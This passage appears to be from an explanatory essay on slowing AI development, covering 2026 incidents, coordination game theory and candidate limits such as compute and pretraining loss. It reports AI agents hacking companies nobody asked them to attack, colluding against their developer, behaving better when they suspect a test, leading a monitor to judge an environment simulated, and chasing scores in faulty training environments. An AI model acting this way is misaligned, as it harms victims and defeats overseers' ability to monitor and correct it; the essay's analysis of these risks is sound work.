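Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction s of the scenarios and always behaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate r in the rest. Its overall score is then (1 − s) × r. If the model never suspects a test, a score of 3.1% means it misbehaves 3.1% of the time. If it suspects a test in half the scenarios, it misbehaves in 6.2% of the others. If it suspects a test in 92% of the scenarios, it misbehaves in 39% of the rest, which is the same as Mythos 5's score. In that extreme case, the new model would be no safer than the old one when it believed its actions were real.

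These proportions are invented, and Mythos 5 presumably suspected some tests as well. The 3.1% figure could instead be too high, because a model that regards a test as a game with no victims might behave worse in it than in real use. In the four break-ins, models did harm while treating real systems as part of an exercise. In Anthropic's simulated version of one of them, the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

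Researchers could compare scenarios in which a model expresses suspicion with those in which it doesn't. This helps only if models write down what influences them, which Anthropic cautions they do not always do. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no strategic deception, but the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% still deserves some weight, because a separate test gives some reason to think the models have really changed. On that test, Anthropic's newer production models showed less biased reasoning, and adding alignment exercises to training reduced the bias further. But the score can't show how much of the improvement will carry over to real use, so a user and a skeptic can both cite it with some justification.

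### Whether small failures will come before large ones

How alarming these incidents are depends partly on whether worse ones will also come with a warning. Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in Asterisk magazine in April 2025. Cotra was then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

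Narayanan thought safety should not depend on preventing every escape. If weak models spread and cause trouble, people build defenses that can improve as the models do. If a safety measure prevents all small failures and then breaks, the first failure anyone has to deal with may involve a very powerful model. Cotra replied that this assumed the defenders would keep up, partly by using AI to defend against AI. But misaligned systems might cooperate with one another, and then people could not rely on some of them to restrain the others.

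Cotra then asked whether Narayanan also expected a clear warning before it was too late. He did, and said that if none came, the most likely reason would be a failure to measure the right things. He gave three reasons for expecting gradual change. He thought the technology would naturally develop that way, and that researchers could make the change more gradual by how they organized their work. He also argued that without this assumption, policymakers would be like someone told to prepare at great cost for aliens who might land tomorrow. That last argument is a reason to want gradual change, and a good reason to look for something measurable, but it isn't evidence that the change will be gradual.

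Cotra's main fear was that AI companies would use their models mostly to build better models. They would sell just enough products to keep investors interested, and the outside world would see little until a far more capable system arrived. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected AI to learn much of what it needed from use in the real world.

The chance that the first failure people notice is a catastrophe depends on how common minor failures are and how many of them people notice. Suppose minor failures are R times as common as catastrophes, and people notice a fraction d of the minor failures and every catastrophe. Then they notice R × d minor failures for each catastrophe, and that chance is 1/(1 + Rd). If there are ten minor failures for each catastrophe and people notice all of them, the chance is 1 in 11. If people notice only one minor failure in ten, it is 1 in 2.

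Narayanan expects R to be large and thinks better measurement can keep d high. In Cotra's scenario, general ability arrives in one jump, which lowers R, and most of the early trouble stays inside companies, which lowers d for everyone else. Models that hid their failures would lower d for the companies too. The calculation assumes that R and d stay the same as models improve, and much of the disagreement between Narayanan and Cotra is about whether they will.

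Narayanan was unusually specific about what would change his mind. He would accept that some level of capability was too dangerous to build if cyberattackers gained ground on defenders as models improved. He proposed measuring this with regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the US defense research agency DARPA ended in 2016. He would also be impressed if an AI system learned a real-world skill almost entirely in a lab. And he would change his views substantially if there were records from inside AI companies of models running teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, which is a step in that direction but falls well short of what he described.

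Cotra would be reassured to find that AI needs vast amounts of data from each new job before it can do that job well. Harm would then appear first in small forms, and people would have many chances to correct it. They would get much less warning if practice on games, programming and simulations carried over easily to the rest of the world.

Cotra also pressed Narayanan on what he would do if a warning came late, such as a trial showing that AI could already help untrained people make a deadly virus. He hoped that earlier tests would have caught the trend, and he would rather tighten controls on laboratory materials than pause AI. But he agreed that some version of a pause could be justified if the evidence was strong and the pause would keep the ability out of attackers' hands.

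The incidents of 2026 offer some support for each of their views. Small failures did come before larger ones, as Narayanan expected. Agents were passing unauthorized messages two months before the attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, Hugging Face recovered and OpenAI improved its monitoring. Anthropic has added tests for the faults it found. This looks like the gradual building of defenses that Narayanan described.

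However, nobody acted on the early signs in time. OpenAI learned of the break-in after its victim did, and Anthropic took seven months to find its earliest case. That fits his point about poor measurement, but it also means that d was low at two of the companies best placed to raise it. Hundreds of agents cooperated against their developer's wishes, and Cotra had given this kind of cooperation as a reason not to rely on AI to police AI. Anthropic also found that a new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, even without any attempt by the model to hide it, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

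None of this shows whether people would detect a much more capable model. The agents at OpenAI made little effort to avoid human attention, so the fact that people noticed them is weak evidence about agents that try to hide.

### Whose minds the incidents changed

Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement as the two reasons for deciding that AI development must slow down. Amodei argues that the agents in the attack did little damage because they were not capable of much more, and that a later group that was equally misaligned but more capable could cause a catastrophe. Amodei grants that the attack is easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. NASA discounted the damage to its O-rings for much the same reason.

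Some who played the incidents down had other reasons. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar blamed mainly a failure of containment and argued that the security basics of the past three decades still determine the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI's agents had no such opening, and got out by exploiting a flaw in other software, Fortune reported. Better containment will stop today's agents, but it has to keep improving as they do. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers say security controls alone will not be enough.

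Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises the question of whether the disclosure was partly marketing. One of the firm's analysts mockingly paraphrased Anthropic as boasting that it had outdone OpenAI by three break-ins to one. The article also correctly notes that neither company's models would have hacked anything without instructions to hack. Those instructions explain why the models were attacking computers at all, but not why they attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack.

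The incidents led to some practical changes inside the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their monitoring, and Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in its models from very low to low, citing the incidents that had come to light. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a release in September after alignment tests. The employees' letter and the chief executives' statements came within two months of OpenAI's disclosure. It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused, because the letter and Amodei's essay were also responses to recursive self-improvement.

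Polls show little sign that the incidents changed US public opinion, which already favored a slower pace. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 US adults in late September, after the incidents and the executives' statements. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The share who said "too quickly" was 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), conducted in February before any of the incidents was public, and 71% in a YouGov (2026) poll in early May. The pollsters asked different questions, and 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", so small differences mean little, but the polls would probably have shown a large shift after July.

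Most Americans, then, do not think AI is going great, but they may not be worried about the same things as Amodei. About eight in ten of those polled in September wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose first concern, self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate, would remain even if a model never left its sandbox.

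## Why rivals need a limit that all can see

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, but that doesn't determine where anyone should stop. Rivals who want to hold back together must choose the same limit, and each must be able to see whether the others are keeping to it. Enemies have sometimes managed this without negotiating. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) asked how they had done so with nuclear weapons, which no country had used in war since 1945.

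A ban on any use of nuclear weapons is clearer than a limit on their size, because everyone can tell when someone has broken it. By about 1960, nuclear weapons could be less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners saw no reason to treat the small ones as special. Judged by the damage alone, they were right. But in an argument that Schelling recounts, a limit on size has "no natural stopping place". If one side used a small nuclear bomb, the other might answer with a slightly larger one, and nobody could say which size was too big.

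The armies fighting in Europe in World War II did not use poison gas on the battlefield. A rule that allowed a little gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which armies could hardly have settled in the middle of a war. In the Korean War, the United States never bombed airbases in China, and the understanding was that Chinese bombing raids had to start from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria therefore touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. These stops kept both sides within a limit that both could recognize, even though the stops themselves look pointless.

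AI capability increases by degrees, like the size of a bomb, so it has no obvious dividing line like the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. If developers agreed to build nothing more than 10% better than today's best model, someone would ask why the limit shouldn't be 11%. The 2023 open letter chose GPT-4, a conspicuous limit because it was the best model at the time, but a model loses that status once somebody builds a better one. Letting AI do AI research might have been a clearer line, but companies crossed it gradually, starting with models that helped engineers write code. Developers could instead use a number, such as a cap on compute, if they could agree on one and check that everyone kept to it.

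A conspicuous limit can be set short of the point where the danger begins, but it will then rule out some harmless things. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny nuclear explosions in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously reject the idea without argument. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon meant to kill people while sparing buildings, objected partly because they expected its mildness to tempt commanders to use it. They feared that this would lead, step by step, to the use of larger nuclear weapons. A visible limit on AI would likewise stop some harmless models, such as one that would only have improved doctors' notes.

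Visible limits can also wear away. In 1953, John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wanted to remove the taboo on nuclear weapons. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the weapons, and Schelling thought this record had become a reason not to use them. AI developers have no such record to protect. But the nuclear limit did not depend on a treaty. Soviet officials in the 1960s denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, while their government spent heavily on aircraft that would be useful only in a non-nuclear war.

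### When the danger enforces the agreement

Climate treaties face a problem similar to the one AI developers face. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, even if it cuts none itself, so each is tempted to leave the work to the rest. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett asked what changes if emissions above a certain level would cause a catastrophe.

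If countries know exactly what level would trigger the catastrophe, and the catastrophe would be far worse than the effort of avoiding it, the temptation to leave the work to others largely disappears. A country that failed to do its share would bring the catastrophe on itself, which is why Barrett describes nature as the enforcer. Each country therefore wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. This makes it a coordination game, like deciding which side of the road to drive on. A treaty can work well because it only has to assure each country that the others will do their part.

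When nobody knows what level would trigger the catastrophe, a country that does less than its share only makes the catastrophe somewhat more likely. It keeps all the money it saves, while everyone shares the added risk. Countries then have a reason to free-ride again, and in Barrett's model, treaties normally achieve little. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters much less than uncertainty about the level that triggers it.

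Suppose five AI developers are approaching a danger threshold, and each would lose 100 in a disaster. They can reduce the risk through restraint, one unit of which might be a month's delay to one developer's next model. The number of units needed to avoid the disaster is unknown, but equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. Each unit therefore cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth 2 to each developer and 10 to all five. The developer that provides the unit gives up 3, so the group gains 7 overall but that developer loses 1. Acting alone, no developer provides any, so the disaster is certain and each loses 100. If each had provided ten units, they would have avoided the disaster and given up only 30 each.

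The developers' prospects improve if they learn that it takes exactly 50 units, even though this is the worst case they had considered and twice the average. If 49 units are in place, the developer that provides the last one loses 3 by doing so but avoids a loss of 100. The table shows what each developer loses if it provides either ten units or none.

| Developers holding back | Threshold unknown: loss if holding back | Threshold unknown: loss if not | Threshold known: loss if holding back | Threshold known: loss if not |
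|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | – | 30 | – |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 130 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 130 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 130 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 80 | 130 | 100 |
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |

With an unknown threshold, a developer that quits a five-way agreement cuts its loss from 30 to 20, and it saves the same 10 however many others are holding back. With a known threshold, quitting the same agreement raises its loss from 30 to 100, so no developer that trusts the other four would quit. Trust still matters, because a developer that holds back while another doesn't has wasted its 30.

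The developers do not need to know the threshold exactly. If its possible values span R units, each unit within that span is worth 100/R to the developer that provides it. The developer gives up 3 to provide a unit, so it at least breaks even when R is 33 or less. Narrowing the span from 50 units to 33 would therefore be enough to make an agreement hold, as long as each developer expected the others to do their share.

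A larger disaster has a similar effect. If a developer would lose more than 150 in the disaster, cutting the risk by 2 percentage points is worth more than 3 to that developer, who should then hold back whatever the others do. Someone who expects extinction should therefore not be tempted to free-ride, as long as holding back lowers the risk. Holding back may lower the risk very little if a rival would take the same step a month later.

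### What students did with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They divided the students into groups of ten and gave each person €11 to spend on poker chips. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought too few in total, every member lost about €15. A separate €20 for each student ensured that nobody lost their own money.

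Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Neither the proposal nor the pledge was binding. The instructions did not mention the climate. The students played five practice rounds with changing partners before playing once for real money.

When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the number but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all ten groups suffered the loss, as did ten more groups when both the number and the loss were uncertain. Sixteen of those 20 groups had bought too few chips to have any chance of success.

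Students who did not know the threshold proposed more ambitious targets, averaging about 166 chips, and then bought fewer than half that many. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. The incentives explain much of this. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each €1 chip in that range cut the risk by one percentage point. This was worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also received the 5-cent bonus. The buyer therefore lost 80 cents net, while the ten players together gained €1 overall.

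The theory also predicts that, with a loss of €15 and a net cost of 95 cents for each expensive chip, cooperation will hold only if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg compared five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), with ten groups of ten students for each.

| Chips the group might need | Width of range | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
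|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 game, where the range was only slightly wider, every group suffered the loss. The figures in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups rather than a replication. The later work adds the three ranges in between, and their results fit the prediction well.

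These students played only once, and the range never changed. Real negotiators may start out very unsure of the threshold and learn more as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at an Australian university. Groups of six contributed money over ten rounds, and members of any group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, but some of them learned a narrower range before the sixth round.

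A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 did not reliably raise contributions. Narrowing it to $108–132 did, raising the average from $101 without a warning to $124. Seven of those ten groups gave at least $120, compared with three of ten without a warning, but with so few groups that difference could be chance. Only two of the seven gave the $132 needed to be completely safe, or $22 of each player's $40. A late warning may therefore increase contributions but still leave them too low.

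### What the chips leave out

The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about the threshold can itself break an agreement. The students in the 2012 games came from the same population and played under the same rules, but their behavior changed sharply when the threshold became uncertain. They did not seem confused about the odds, since their guesses at the threshold averaged close to the right value. Cautious students behaved no differently from the rest.

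The success rates are not forecasts for AI companies or governments. Each version had only ten groups, so a rate of four in ten is very rough. The players were also anonymous equals who could not inspect or punish one another. Companies deal with each other for years, can admit inspectors and can ask governments to fine anyone who cheats, all of which should make cooperation easier.

AI developers face other obstacles to cooperation that the students did not. Every student knew that a threshold existed and what the odds were, but AI developers disagree about both. The students also made their own decisions, while a chief executive may have to persuade a board and investors. Hurlstone and colleagues report that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, so people who doubt that a danger point exists may cooperate even less than the students did.

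In the 2012 article, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should not rely on fear of the catastrophe. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. These restrictions made a country better off joining if it expected the others to join, whether or not anyone knew where the danger point was.

The same approach would work in the example with five developers. A developer that skips its ten units saves 30 and adds 20 to its own expected loss. It gains 10 overall, so any penalty above 10 would leave it worse off for skipping them. But somebody has to know which developer skipped its units. A penalty can therefore make up for not knowing the danger threshold only if everyone can see the limit that triggers it.

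### How a race makes caution expensive

Unlike the students, who lost nothing when another player kept more money, AI developers can lose a great deal when a rival gets ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

Each of n teams has a skill level between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

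In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, so all choose the same safety level, s, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so this raises the team's expected payoff by dse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by d, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

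With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity (e) cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. The next table applies the model's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2, which means that a team can make up for half of the largest possible gap in skill by giving up all safety.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
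| Nothing, not even its own skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose by being reckless. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

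Knowing how close rivals are makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for a limit that all can see, since checking whether a rival is keeping to the limit might also reveal how close it is.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on how predictable the race is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck, teams that learned they were close together cut corners, while teams that learned they were far apart competed less. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

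On balance, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities was safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead was almost enough to decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when a new technology refines an existing one. Frontier models may fit that description fairly well, so the warning about too much knowledge could still apply to them. Inspectors could avoid this problem by reporting only whether a company is within the limit, not how capable its models are.

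Checking can also make the final stage of a race less stable, even if it slows the race during development, as it does in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In that model, a larger catastrophe does not make the players more willing to wait, because both suffer it whoever goes first. In the five-developer example, by contrast, a developer will hold back alone if the loss is large enough, because its restraint always lowers the risk.

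All these models depend heavily on how much the winner gains. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning would let one country dominate the others completely. If they are right, e is lower than many people assume and countries have less reason to cut corners. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause, and includes cases where the technology's harms outweigh the benefits of winning. The leading state may then pause, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

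### Whether a few people could simply agree

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, is impatient with talk of arms races and game theory. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, and Grace doubts that a pause would fail to happen if the four of them decided on it together. One of them has been a world team champion at the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Grace thinks they could persuade the other people they need and work out how to check on one another. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace doubts that he could not be moved by reason or incentives.

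The race model gives this some support, since fewer teams and less hostility between them both reduce the risk. The experiments do too. In an earlier climate game that Barrett discusses, the players knew the threshold but could not communicate, and only half the groups succeeded, which Barrett attributes to the lack of communication. In the 2012 experiment, 18 of the 20 groups that could communicate and knew the threshold succeeded, though their game also differed in other ways. If the executives have barely talked to each other, they have not tried the easiest remedy.

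However, talking did not help the students much when the threshold was unknown. Counting the leader of China, Grace's list has five people, the same as the number of developers in the example. If four of them held back and the fifth refused, each of the four would lose 50 instead of 100, so their agreement would be worth making even without the fifth. But each of the four would still save 10 by quietly breaking it. Probably the best argument for Grace's optimism is that a violator is easier to catch when there are only a few parties, but this works only if they have agreed on what counts as breaking the agreement.

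Grace's question is also a fair challenge to the executives' sincerity. In the example, a developer that expects to lose more than 150 should hold back even without an agreement. An executive who speaks of a risk to all humanity and keeps building must either privately expect a smaller loss or think the company's restraint would hardly lower the risk because others would go ahead. Amodei's worry about losing the lead to China is an example of the second reason.

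All four executives backed a slowdown five months after Grace's post, which suggests that they agreed in principle more easily than most people had assumed. But the students who did not know their threshold had also found it easy to propose an ambitious target, and then bought fewer than half the chips.

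## What could be measured to set a limit

The executives who backed a slowdown in September had no number to write into an agreement. A useful number would rise as models became more dangerous, and each company would need to be able to check that its rivals were staying below it. By December 2026 the main candidates were the compute used to train a model, how well the model predicts text after pretraining, its combined score on many tests, and the share of the research on the next model that is done by AI.

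### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Under all three laws, developers can still build models above the threshold, but they take on extra safety duties.

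Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, so a limit on compute can apply before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors compute as the measure for this reason, and because tests for dangerous abilities can miss the ones nobody thought to look for.

Compute also leaves physical traces. Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A data center with 100,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had, and for how long, could calculate the largest training run it might have finished. The inspector would need more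 access to find the size of the actual run, because the company can also use the chips to run experiments or serve customers.

A fixed compute threshold, however, permits more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. After two years, a developer using 10²⁶ operations could train a model that would require 36 times as much compute with today's methods. To keep the permitted capability constant, regulators would have to halve the threshold roughly every four and a half months.

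The American thresholds may already be too high. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. So nobody outside the company had managed to check the compute, although it is easy to check in principle.

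机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. With sixfold gains each year, that tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about 15 months of progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even if nothing restrained the speed of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, because experiments, practice tasks and creating artificial training data all use it. Much of this use falls outside the final run, which is one reason some proposals would cap a company's total research compute instead.

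Regulators can revise a threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without Parliament's full approval. They suggest lowering a threshold whenever a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute. That would keep the limit current, but regulators would also need good capability tests, and they would learn about each gain in efficiency only after somebody had used it.

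Capability can also grow unnoticed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws that assumed progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. The compute for that extra reasoning is spread over millions of answers, so it doesn't appear in the training total.

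### Pretraining loss

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a network, while pretraining loss indicates how much the network learned from that training. If the network gives the correct next token of a text a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The first network's perplexity is 2, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

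*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many other techniques in AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan summarizes the proposal, each company would promise not to cross each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

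Loss has some advantages over compute. Efficiency gains lower loss, so they would not make a loss limit outdated the way they do a compute limit. Loss keeps falling after models have reached full marks on ordinary tests, and developers can measure it early, before later training teaches a model to act on its own. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because greater efficiency accounts for so much of the recent acceleration.

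Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Loss fell from 0.902 for o3, released in April 2025, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. At the old rate, that drop would have taken more than six years.

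The flat loss curve before 2026 complicates the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

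Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successful attempts. The table gives the figures from Kaplan's post as 机器之心 reports them. The capability score combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
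| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude gained more than ten points while its loss stayed the same. Among the OpenAI models, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

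The table does not show that Anthropic's networks predict text three times as well as OpenAI's, because loss depends on which text a company uses for the test and how it divides that text into tokens. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on its own code. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by running every company's network on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character, though a network trained mostly on programs would still do better on a text full of programs. Mowshowitz thinks comparing each company's models with one another would be useful enough to start with. That would show whether a company was speeding up, but it would not be enough to set a shared limit, because a fall of 0.01 in loss on one company's text may be a bigger improvement than the same fall on another's.

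Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once it becomes a limit, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Developers usually adjust a network in ever smaller steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. They could change how they do this so that the loss stays higher, then make up the difference in post-training. They could also train the network partly on something other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a worse figure does a company almost no harm. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that making a capability score look worse is harder because the company must either weaken its product or lie to its auditors.

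That argument is weaker for a model with no customers. In December, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, and its best released model scored 179.4. A company could test an internal model less thoroughly than its products and so report a lower score without lying outright, though an evaluator working inside the company might notice.

The third drawback is that, in Kaplan's view, preventing companies from improving pretraining could make models less aligned. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, probably with smaller networks. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score at the expense of the task. Kaplan links some of the recent incidents to faulty environments. The evidence that better pretraining helps comes from an automated audit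 of four models that went through post-training together. Misalignment scores fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10, 2.79 and then 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

Four models is a small sample, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behavior in the tests. OpenAI worries about lower loss because it has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also gives developers better monitors. Neither company has shown which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether a limit on loss would be harmful, as Kaplan's view implies, or helpful, as OpenAI's does.

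The two proposals are closer than they seem from the argument, because Pachocki had already asked for measurements besides loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Even with better measurement, companies could not use loss to predict when a model will gain a particular capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would be fatal, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. A company can forecast fairly well that its next network will predict text better, but it cannot forecast the loss at which a model becomes able to deceive its testers. A limit on loss would therefore have to be an agreed stopping point rather than an estimate of where the danger starts.

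### Capability scores

Developers could instead test what a finished model can do. Single tests are poor for this, because models soon get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one score. It builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model's expected result on a benchmark is

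1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply results on that benchmark improve with capability. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1. A model at 150 should get 50% right, one at 160 should get 73%, and one at 190 should get 98%. A model at 200 would get only about one percentage point more, so scoring models that strong requires harder benchmarks. The method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so models need not all take the same tests.

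The index is attractive as a basis for a limit mainly because it covers reinforcement learning and everything else that changes what a model can do. It also rises at a fairly steady pace. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but outsiders can test internal models only if the company lets them.

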